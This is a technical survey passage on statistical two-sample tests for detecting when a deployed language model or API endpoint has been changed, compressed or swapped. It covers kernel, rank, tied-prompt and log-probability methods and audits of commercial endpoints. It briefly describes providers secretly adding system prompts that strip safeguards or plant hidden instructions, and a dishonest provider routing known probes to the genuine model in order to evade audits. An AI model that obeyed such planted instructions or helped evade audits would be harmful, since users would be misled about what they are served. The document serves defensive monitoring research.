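Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2021), in *Sparse Uniformity Testing*, found that below a certain batch size, no test can guarantee to detect a sparse change, however large the change is required to be. Theirs is a one-sample result. It compares a single batch with a known distribution in which all d categories are equally likely. For 10,000 categories, and with constants omitted, the thresholds are:

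| Changed categories | Smallest workable batch | Best kind of test above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | chi-square |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | chi-square |
| 100 | 10,000 | chi-square |
| 16 | 92,000 | maximum-type tests and higher criticism |

The last threshold is d ln d, which applies whenever the number of changed categories is well below √d. To see why it is so high, suppose that eight of the 16 changed categories double in probability and the other eight disappear. In a batch of 10,000, chance alone leaves about 3,700 categories empty, so the eight that disappeared make no visible difference. In a batch of 92,000, chance leaves only about one category empty, so the eight missing ones are obvious.

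The size of the change is limited because probabilities can't fall below zero. Sixteen categories out of 10,000 start with 0.16% of the total probability, so rearranging it among them produces an L1 distance of at most about 0.3%. However, the theorem concerns the change of a given size that is hardest to detect. If one of the 16 categories took all the probability of the other 15, it would appear about 16 times in a batch of 10,000, and a maximum-type test would easily detect it.

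For sparse changes, Bhattacharya and Mukherjee's procedure runs two maximum-type tests and a version of higher criticism, and reports a change if any of the three does. They prove that it has the lowest possible boundary, including the constant, when the batch is much larger than d (ln d)³, which is about 8 million here. For smaller batches that still exceed d ln d, a maximum-type test is optimal apart from the constant.

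They leave the comparison of two unknown distributions to future work. Their impossibility result still applies to that problem, because anyone who knows the old distribution can generate a reference batch from it. A two-sample test that worked with smaller batches than the result allows would therefore also solve the one-sample problem, which the result rules out. This argument doesn't show which tests are best for two batches.

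### Choosing between a sum and a selective test

DELVE, the pooled word-frequency test described earlier, also sums over words. If all the words are about equally common and each changed word shifts by a given number of standard errors, DELVE's signal is proportional to the number of changed words divided by √N, where N is the vocabulary size. Cai and colleagues show that DELVE reaches full power at the strengths in Donoho and Kipnis's model when at least about √N words change. DELVE is weaker when fewer words change. For that case, they suggest replacing the sum with a maximum, but leave this to future work.

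The table shows this trade-off for 10,000 equally common words that each appear about 100 times per batch. It gives the approximate increase in each changed word's frequency that a test needs for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The sum in the table is Pearson's chi-square. DELVE doesn't divide by each word's count, so it needs smaller increases than chi-square when few words change, about 270% for one word and 67% for 16. When 100 or more words change, the two sums need nearly the same increase.

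| Changed words | Pearson's chi-square | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500% | 92% |
| 16 | 79% | 51% |
| 100 | 29% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 24% |

Either sum starts to outperform the smallest p-value somewhere between 16 and 100 changed words, where 100 is the square root of the 10,000 categories. The thresholds are similar in Arias-Castro and colleagues' theory for normal measurements. With 10,000 categories, a sum is essentially optimal in that theory when 100 or more change, and a maximum-type test is essentially optimal when 10 or fewer do. In between, higher criticism can detect changes that both other tests miss.

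People monitoring a model rarely know in advance how many categories will change, so they can run both a sum test and a selective test, each at half the allowed false-alarm rate. Halving the rate reduces power only slightly. With 10,000 categories, it raises the threshold for the smallest p-value from 4.56 to 4.71 standard errors.

### Using the list of flagged categories

A sum gives only a single number, but higher criticism also lists every category whose p-value is at or below the one where the maximum occurred. Kipnis used this to compare the Federalist Papers known to be by Alexander Hamilton with those known to be by James Madison. Of the 1,500 most common words, the method flagged 378, including 63 from a list that earlier researchers had chosen by hand for having little to do with topic. The 378 words are a quarter of the vocabulary, far more than its square root (39), so the difference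 isn't sparse in the theoretical sense.

The method still worked well for identifying authors. It attributed all 12 disputed papers to Madison, as the earlier researchers had. In a test on 11,669 literary works by 488 authors, it was more accurate than Pearson's chi-square and three other measures of similarity. *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis* (2024) applies the same approach to the authorship of biblical texts. One advantage there is that nobody has to select the words beforehand.

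A monitor can use the list to decide which responses to read first, and the counts show whether each flagged phrase became more or less common. But the list can include categories that didn't change and miss ones that did. With 16 changed words at r = 1.1 and the maximum at a p-value of 0.0005, the list will contain about 11 or 12 words on average, five of them by chance, and will leave out more than half of the words that really changed. Donoho and Jin find that some changes are detectable overall even though nobody could reliably identify the individual items affected. The maximum always occurs somewhere, so even an unchanged model produces a list. The list is therefore worth reading only if the overall test is significant, and a fair test of a flagged phrase requires a fresh batch.

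A word can also be flagged because two batches discuss different topics. Kipnis found that the words with the smallest p-values tended to be those an author used at a steady rate from document to document, which suggests that they reflect style more than topic. Words can come in bursts in real text, so Kipnis doesn't trust the binomial model there and instead ranks a document's score against the scores of other documents by the same author. A monitor could rank a new batch against earlier batches from an unchanged model in the same way, though with 19 earlier batches the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 20.

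Flagging a word also doesn't explain why it became more common. OpenAI traced the increase in "goblin" by dividing up ChatGPT's traffic. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The cause was a reward used to train that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Further searching also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

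## Free text, where the list of categories is not fixed

The tests described so far need at least some categories that appear more than once. Refusal labels and common words easily meet that condition, but whole answers often don't. Even a 50-token answer can take about 10²⁵⁵ forms with Llama 3's vocabulary.

A test depends on how often two answers to the same prompt match exactly. Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long, and two answers that have matched so far have an 80% chance of matching on the next token. Then about one pair in 70,000 matches exactly. A set of 250 answers contains 31,125 pairs, so more often than not it has no exact match. If the chance per token is 70%, only about one pair in 56 million matches.

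When every answer is unique, no pairs match within or across batches. Z and the estimated squared distance D are then both zero, T is zero divided by zero, and the observed L1 distance is at its maximum. Reshuffling the batch labels changes none of these values, so the permutation p-value is 1, even if the new version answers in a different language.

### Answers that nobody has seen before

A new batch of free text nearly always contains answers that are missing from the reference batch, and that alone isn't evidence of a change. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next answer will be new is roughly the share of reference answers that appear only once. If 30 of 250 reference answers appear once, about 12% of further answers from the same model will be new. If all 250 appear once, nearly every further answer will be new.

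Making each text in the reference batch a category and putting everything else under "other" produces false alarms. The reference batch then has no "other" answers, while a new batch of 250 from the same model has about 30 in this example. Fisher's exact test gives that table a p-value below one in a billion. The p-value is valid only if each "other" answer could have landed in either batch, but the analyst defined "other" as whatever the reference batch lacked.

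A phrase that someone picks after reading both batches has the same problem. One solution is to build the list of categories from a third batch that the test doesn't use. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* mentions that researchers have taken a similar precaution by using a training set to choose similarity scores. Another solution, which works only if software chooses the categories, is to rebuild them every time the permutation test reshuffles the labels, so that the reshuffled batches get the same advantage as the real ones.

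A permutation test is also valid when the categories come from the pooled answers, provided the batch labels are not used to form them. For example, a program could sort all 500 answers into 20 groups by topic and then count the answers from each batch in each group.

### What each way of grouping hides

A usable test of free text has to treat some different answers as alike, or at least as similar. Just as a refusal label ignores how a refusal is worded, every such grouping hides some changes:

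| What the monitor records | A change that it can miss |
|---|---|
| Word counts | "Safe, not dangerous" becomes "dangerous, not safe" |
| Length of the answer | Every word changes but the length stays the same |
| Approximate meaning | A phone number has one wrong digit |

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduced each text to a single number, such as its word count, a sentiment score or a measure of how varied its vocabulary is. They then compared batches of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the batches' cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones have at most 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 15 percentage points.

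They had five OpenAI models write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets each. The models belong to the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations, and OpenAI retired four of them in January 2024, so the results say little about how different today's models are. To measure sensitivity, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from one model with texts from its successor. They then compared collections of 22,000 texts in which the successor's share differed by a few percentage points. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the test reported a difference:

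| Feature | 10 points | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Vocabulary variety | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning, as one number | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All features, with Bonferroni correction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Word count was the best single feature. Testing every feature with a Bonferroni correction was nearly as sensitive and does not require guessing the right feature in advance.

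But the cut-offs are suspiciously sharp. A test at the 5% level should flag roughly one comparison in 20 even when nothing differs, so the long runs of zero detections suggest that the paired collections shared most of their texts. Two batches collected separately would differ more by chance, and detection would fall off gradually as the change got smaller.

Dima and colleagues also added a hidden line to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B, which was writing book reviews. The line told the model to ignore the statement that followed, which called it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever". The reviews looked normal to a reader, but across 3,000 of them the average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42 (p ≈ 10⁻²⁶). A line calling the model the brightest and happiest also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test therefore detected a change, but anyone inferring the hidden instruction from the direction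 of the shift would have got the second one wrong.

Approximate meaning usually comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For the "meaning" row in the table, Dima and colleagues reduced the embedding to one number, which probably discarded most of its information. A test can use the whole list instead. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) describes the most popular way to do this, a similarity score that decreases with the distance between two lists along a bell-shaped curve. With that score and a large enough batch, the test will detect any difference between the two distributions of embeddings, but it can't detect differences between texts that have the same embedding.

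In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) define the general problem in terms of embedded responses, but their example uses only "yes" and "no". They asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, with and without full stops after the initials. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to one version and 94.8% to the other. By the batch-size formula for two rates, about 210 answers to each version would detect this difference with 80% power. A small edit to a probe can therefore cause a detectable shift even when the categories are coarse, so every character of the probe set should stay the same from batch to batch.

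*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML 2026, applies a two-sample test to a model's hidden states (its internal representation of a text) to detect attacks among incoming prompts.

### Partial credit for similar answers

A test can give each pair of answers a similarity score instead of sorting answers into groups. Such a scoring function is called a kernel if its scores correspond to comparing lists of features. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses kernels to define the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, across a class of functions determined by the kernel.

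In practice nobody has to search through the functions, because the square of the MMD depends only on average similarity scores. Gao and colleagues use the squared version and call it the MMD. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Score each pair of answers to the same prompt. Pairs of answers to different prompts score zero.
2. Average the scores over all pairs within the reference batch, and do the same for the new batch. The usual formula, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out, leaves out each answer's pairing with itself.
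3. Average the scores over all pairs with one answer from each batch.
4. Add the two within-batch averages and subtract twice the across-batch average.

The simplest kernel, the exact-match kernel, is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. With it, the four steps estimate the squared Euclidean distance by counting matching pairs, as in the earlier method, so the result is a multinomial test. When the batches are the same size, the statistic differs from Plunkett and Park's D only in dividing the within-batch counts by n(n − 1) instead of n².

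Gao and colleagues compared it with two kernels that count partial matches. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The all-substrings kernel counts every run of tokens that the two answers share, wherever it appears.

Suppose the reference batch has two answers, "The bank opened early" and "The bank closed late", and the new batch has "It opened early today" and "It closed late today". If each word is one token, the scores are:

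| | Exact match | Hamming | All substrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair within the reference batch | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Pair within the new batch | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the four pairs across batches | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Estimated MMD | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The exact-match kernel is 0 for any two of the four answers because they are all different. The Hamming kernel doesn't count "opened early", which appears in both batches, because the phrase has moved by one position. The batches therefore look further apart than they do with the all-substrings kernel, which adds 3 points for "opened", "early" and "opened early".

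The Hamming kernel is closer to the earlier tests than it looks. Gao and colleagues show that it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For a single prompt, the MMD is the squared Euclidean distance between the two versions' token probabilities at each position, summed over positions. In effect, the test replaces one table of whole answers, which is too sparse to use, with 50 tables of single tokens, which contain many matching pairs.

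The Hamming MMD can't detect a change that leaves all those tables the same. Suppose a model says "Yes, always" half the time and "No, never" the other half, and an update switches it to "Yes, never" and "No, always". The first word is still "Yes" half the time and the second is still "always" half the time, so the Hamming MMD is zero. An exact-match test would detect this change with a handful of answers. The all-substrings kernel would also detect it, and given enough answers it can detect any difference, but it is very slow to compute.

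### A direct comparison

Gao and colleagues tested the three kernels on models with known changes. They gave each model 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each 100 characters long, and asked it to continue the text for up to 50 tokens. Each batch had 250 answers, an average of 10 per prompt, so two batches together contain about 5,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt.

Gao and colleagues compared altered versions of five models with the originals at full 32-bit precision, using ten sets of prompts and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The altered versions stored their numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark, which nudges the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognise the text. To find the p-values, the researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of batches from the unaltered model. The permutation test had similar power in a smaller check.

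Besides the kernels, they tried two statistics that treat each distinct text as its own category. One was the L1 distance between observed frequencies, and the other was Chan and colleagues' Z, multiplied by a constant.

The Hamming kernel did best, with a median power of 77.4% at 10 answers per prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the exact-match kernel was close to useless on the Wikipedia task but did much better on programming problems:

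| Prompts | Kernel | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Exact match | 4% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Wikipedia | Hamming | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Programming | Exact match | 46% | 77% | 16% | 5% |
| Programming | Hamming | 99% | 100% | 32% | 6% |

This is probably because code has fewer natural continuations than an encyclopedia article, so identical answers are more common. On Wikipedia prompts, matches are so rare that the test with the exact-match kernel seldom detects a difference, which explains both its low power and its false-alarm rate of 1%.

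A kernel has to give similar texts enough partial credit to affect the test. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Its power on the same three changes to Llama 3 8B was only 14% to 16%. The score was e raised to minus the distance, so two answers 30 edits apart scored about 10⁻¹³, and for long answers the kernel nearly required an exact match.

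Detection rates varied widely between models around the median of 77.4%. The Hamming test always detected the 8-bit versions of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but it detected 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time. It detected even the 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B only 12% of the time. To know what a test can detect, a monitor therefore has to try it on the model being monitored.

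The tests' power also depends on the length of the answers. Tests that treat each text as a category gained a little power as the limit rose from one token to five, but lost most of their power at greater lengths. Kernels that give partial credit kept much more of theirs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* defines the problem the same way but examines only one output token.

Power against the 16-bit versions was much lower. Gao and colleagues report that the other tests could detect these versions reliably with enough answers, while the Hamming test improved slowly. They suggest that the 16-bit and 32-bit models differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture.

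Their sampling method is another possible explanation. They drew each batch with replacement from a stored pool, which had 15,000 answers per prompt for the 32-bit model and 5,000 for each altered version. Drawing the same stored answer twice creates an exact match within a batch, but it can't create one between batches from different pools. At 100 answers per prompt, the largest size they tried, this would produce about 33 extra matches within batches. An exact-match test could therefore report a change even if the two models were identical. At 10 answers per prompt, there would be only about 0.3 extra matches, too few to have much effect on the main comparison.

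The Hamming test also detected light fine-tuning. After Llama 3 8B was trained for 42 steps on 1,000 examples, the test's power was already above 50%, even when the examples were computer code and the probes were Wikipedia snippets. The probes therefore don't have to cover the subject of an update for the test to detect it.

### Different tokenizers and missing spaces

Token counts are comparable only if both versions split text into tokens the same way. A provider that switches to another model family may also switch tokenizers, and the same sentence then becomes a different sequence of tokens. Many APIs also return only text, so the customer may not see the tokens.

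Gao and colleagues handled this by comparing characters, of which the Unicode standard has about 155,000. A 50-token answer can contain hundreds of characters, and the test loses power. For Llama 3 8B, power fell from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit version and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit version. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of 10 raised power to 100% and 96%. A monitor can also apply its own tokenizer to both batches, which keeps the categories fixed whatever the provider does.

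Replacing the whole model is much easier to detect than compressing it. Even when applied to characters, the Hamming test always detected a swap between models from different families. For swaps among four Llama models, its power ranged from 53% to 100%.

Comparing texts position by position makes a test very sensitive to formatting. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the Hamming test on Mistral 7B as served by Hugging Face, and it detected a difference every time. The API omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every other character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the test detected a difference only 21% of the time. The first result was statistically correct, since the outputs did differ, but few customers would care about the difference. Stripping spaces from the start and end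 of every answer before testing avoids this problem.

### Commercial endpoints in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the Hamming test to audit 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as faithful if its answers were consistent with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, since 16-bit precision is widely accepted. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests detected a difference. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

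They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's answers appeared less varied than they should have been. For example, when the prompt was a fragment about a book of interviews, several of its answers named the same publisher and year, while the original model's answers varied. The estimated distance between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the original was 0.03, about the same as the distance between the original and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

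A flag doesn't mean that an endpoint is worse. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B solved 19% of a set of programming problems, compared with 17% for the original weights, while Perplexity's solved none. Nor does passing mean that the model is unaltered. When Gao and colleagues put their own 8-bit versions through the same procedure, it never flagged Llama 3 8B and flagged Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time, although it always flagged the 4-bit versions. Together AI's endpoints all passed, even though the company disclosed that it stored models at reduced precision. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper says that the company didn't see the results before publication.)

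The flags apply to the services as they were in July and August 2024. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while the researchers were still collecting data, and the other companies may have changed theirs many times since.

### Ranking each answer against a trusted copy

Anyone with a model's weights can calculate the probability it assigns to any text, as well as collect its answers. Gao and colleagues tried several tests that use these probabilities. The best one beat the two-sample tests when each batch had fewer than 1,000 answers, but did worse with larger batches. They attribute the worse performance to having calculated probabilities only for the answers that appeared, since calculating them for every possible answer is infeasible.

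Zhu and colleagues avoid that problem by using the trusted copy to turn each answer into a rank. Their rank-based uniformity test works as follows:

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the API once, and generate 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy.
2. Give every answer a score. At each position, the trusted copy lists all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the places in that list of the tokens the answer actually used. An answer made up entirely of the copy's first choices scores zero.
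3. For each prompt, find the share of the copy's 100 answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If 83 score lower and none tie, the rank is 0.83.
4. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's answers, so the ranks should be uniform. If the API serves a different model, its answers may contain more tokens that the copy considers unlikely, and the ranks will bunch up near 1. The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises test. With the n ranks sorted from smallest to largest as r₁, …, rₙ, its statistic is

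ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ )²

which is small when the ranks are evenly spaced.

This method works even when answers appear only once, because it does not rely on matches. It needs only one API answer per prompt, so the monitor can use ordinary questions without repeating any. Zhu and colleagues consider avoiding repetition important because a dishonest provider could recognise repeated probes and send them to the genuine model.

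They compared the rank test with the Hamming test on 100 API answers of up to 30 tokens. In their simulations, the provider sent a share of requests to the compressed model. The table gives each test's power, averaged over shares from 0% to 100%. A test that ignored the data would have a power of 5%.

| Substitute | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
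| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

The rank test was better than the Hamming test at detecting 4-bit versions, but neither was good at detecting 8-bit ones. Both usually detected a system prompt that the provider had secretly added to remove the model's safeguards, with average power of 86% to 90% for the rank test and 75% to 82% for the Hamming test.

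The design of the comparison somewhat favours the rank test. The Hamming test had to divide its 100 API answers among 10 prompts, with 10 answers each, and Gao and colleagues had found that it works better with more prompts. The rank test also used 10,000 answers from the trusted copy. In a later comparison that does not count legitimate differences in providers' settings as changes, *API-TAIL* (2026) found that adapted versions of both tests had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

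The rank test can miss some changes because it reduces each answer to one score. If a new version gives different answers that the trusted copy scores as equally typical, the ranks stay uniform. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the Hamming test needs only samples from the two versions, while the rank test needs the reference model's token probabilities. An outside customer can therefore use the rank test on open-weight models such as Llama, but not to check whether a closed model has changed since last month, because the customer has only the old and new answers.

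## Choosing prompts that make small model changes visible

A monitor can choose prompts whose answers are easy to compare, instead of testing whatever free text a model produces. The best prompts for this have single-token answers, with two tokens about equally likely. The count table then has only two categories, and a tiny change in the model can reduce the count in one of them to zero.

Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs because they lie on the border between two answers. Their monitoring method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), works by finding tied prompts and sending them again later.

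### Ties at low temperature

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The temperature T, which users of an API can often set, controls how the logits z become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature magnifies the differences between logits, so the top token gets nearly all the probability unless another token has almost the same logit.

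Suppose an update raises one token's logit by 0.05. The table shows that token's probability when it was previously tied with one other token, and when it was already ahead by 0.5:

| Temperature | Tied: before | Tied: after | Ahead: before | Ahead: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51.2% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 62.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

Chauvin and colleagues describe this with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If an update changes the logit of token i by a small amount dᵢ, their formula amounts to

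SNR² = [ Σ pᵢdᵢ² − (Σ pᵢdᵢ)² ] / T²

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If the old probabilities are known, the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 6.2/SNR² answers for 80% power. For the tied pair, this means about 9,900 answers at temperature 1 and 99 at temperature 0.1. At 0.01 the probabilities change too much for the formula to apply, but six answers are enough, because all six would be the same 3% of the time with the old model and 96% of the time with the new one.

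As the temperature T approaches zero with a single top token, the bracket shrinks much faster than T², so the SNR goes to zero and small changes become invisible. If two or more tokens tie for the top, the bracket approaches a positive value while 1/T² grows without limit, so the SNR also grows without limit unless the update shifts all the tied logits by the same amount.

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, although in theory these should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variation between identical requests. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two nearby logits in that range often round to the same value. Rounding errors also vary with the other requests a server is processing at the same time. If the top two logits differ by less than this variation, the model can output either token, even at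 temperature zero.

### Finding tied prompts and testing them again

B3IT finds tied prompts by sending random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Trying each prompt three times takes the fewest requests unless more than 75% of prompts are tied, but the advantage over two tries is small. If 1% of prompts are tied, finding one takes about 400 requests with two tries per prompt, 399 with three and 456 with four.

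Suppose a tied prompt returned each of two tokens five times in the reference batch and now returns one of them all ten times. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If five separate prompts all change this way, the probability of such uneven splits by chance is about one in 28 million. The whole comparison uses only 100 output tokens.

B3IT's own rule is simpler. It reports a change if either batch contains a token that is missing from the other. When two tokens are equally likely and each batch has ten answers, the false-alarm rate is about 0.4%. Chauvin and colleagues prove that when a tie between two tokens collapses to one of them, no test can have much smaller errors. (By their bounds, the sum of the false-alarm rate and the probability of a miss is at most ten times the theoretical minimum.)

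The rule is less reliable if the tokens aren't equally likely. A prompt that produces one token 80% of the time and another 20% passes the three-try search about half the time. With ten answers per batch, the rule raises a false alarm in 19% of comparisons on such a prompt. Fisher's test doesn't assume equal probabilities, so its p-value in the example is larger.

Chauvin and colleagues tested five prompts, with 50 reference answers and only three new answers for each. The simple rule would be useless here, because three answers to an unchanged 50–50 prompt are all the same 25% of the time, so at least one of the five prompts would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. The researchers therefore calculated the total variation distance between old and new answers for each prompt and averaged the five distances. Even if the model hasn't changed, all five prompts will each give three identical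 answers about once in 1,000 checks, so a single check of this size can't meet a false-alarm limit of one in a million.

### Results on altered models and live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues measured sensitivity with TinyChange, a benchmark introduced in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It makes altered copies of an open model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights, or removing some weights. Each kind of change comes in many sizes, and the smallest fine-tuning change is one training step on a single example.

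The usual score on this benchmark is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. B3IT averaged 0.9 on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Gao and colleagues' Hamming-kernel test, run at temperature zero, reached only 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87.

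Using more prompts helped more than repeating the same one. Five prompts with ten answers each did better than one prompt with 50.

Tied prompts were also common on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one tied prompt on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and including models that always reason before answering raised it to 78%. They could not search two endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning, which includes the first token.

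A prompt that is tied at one endpoint is seldom tied at another. When two providers serve the same model, the odds that a prompt is tied at one are 2.4 times as high if it is tied at the other. If 3% of prompts are normally tied, about 7% of those tied at one provider would also be tied at the other. Between different models, the odds are only 1.07 times as high. A monitor therefore has to search for tied prompts at each endpoint separately, and probably again after every detected change, because the change will have broken the old ties. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using the same prompts for every endpoint.

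For the monitoring itself, Chauvin and colleagues selected 53 endpoints with tied prompts from an earlier set of 93 and checked them daily for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of these changes matches a public changelog in which the provider Together AI announced that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The rule could easily have missed smaller changes, because the distance is below 0.5 when a tie collapses to whichever token was already slightly more common.

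The method works only if the endpoint has a trustworthy history. *KBF* (2026) points out that a stable history is hard to collect from a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to other companies' models. If a relay has served the wrong model from the start, the method will not detect a change.

### Using probabilities instead of counts

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses these numbers directly, so its data are not counts. The monitor sends the single letter "x" repeatedly and asks for one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The test then has three steps:

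1. Average each token's log-probability over the reference batch, and do the same for the new batch. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
3. Find the p-value with a permutation test.

Reading log-probabilities directly removes the randomness of sampling a token. In the tied-pair example at temperature 1, the update raises the favoured token's log-probability by about 0.025. Detecting this change by counting tokens takes thousands of answers, but a few log-probabilities are enough if they normally fluctuate by less than that. They do fluctuate, for the same reasons that ties occur, so the monitor still needs a statistical test and can't just check whether two responses are identical.

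The benchmark for this method had 58 altered copies of each of five models, or 290 in total:

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Hamming-kernel test | 0.670 | $146 |

The methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, because the 95% confidence intervals for the top two overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). The stated token counts imply that the yearly costs cover one response per prompt each hour. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each version, so collecting a new batch at that rate takes ten hours, whereas the $2.20 for B3IT covers a complete new batch every hour. The AUCs of the two methods aren't directly comparable either, because B3IT was tested on more models and smaller changes.

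Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, was the hardest change to detect. In one small model, a single ordinary training step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a LoRA step.

The hourly checks on 189 endpoints used a stricter rule than a p-value threshold of 0.05. They compared each day's 24 responses with the next day's and flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 changes they flagged, 34 were on open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They flagged none of the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

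The main drawback is that few endpoints return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded did so (23%). Providers can also make one-token requests harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring the output limit to be at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

### Asking for random numbers

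Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their most common answers differ from model to model. A monitor can therefore ask for a random choice and count the few different answers that come back, without having to search for ties. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for things like a random number, a colour or the result of a coin flip. For the median combination of model and prompt, 71% of the responses were the same answer.

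Bruckner then tested whether such answers could verify a model's identity. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where false alarms and missed swaps are equally common, was 7.3% with all 40 prompts and 10.6% with eight prompts and about 120 one-word answers. The comparisons without a swap used alternating answers from one collection period, so they don't include week-to-week changes in the service.

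Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, apply Pearson's chi-square test to five prompts of this kind. They collect 1,000 reference answers and 50 new answers for each prompt, then combine the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(1/2 − pⱼ)]

Here T is the combined statistic, not the temperature. A very small p-value makes its term in T very large, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005, which matches the Bonferroni correction.

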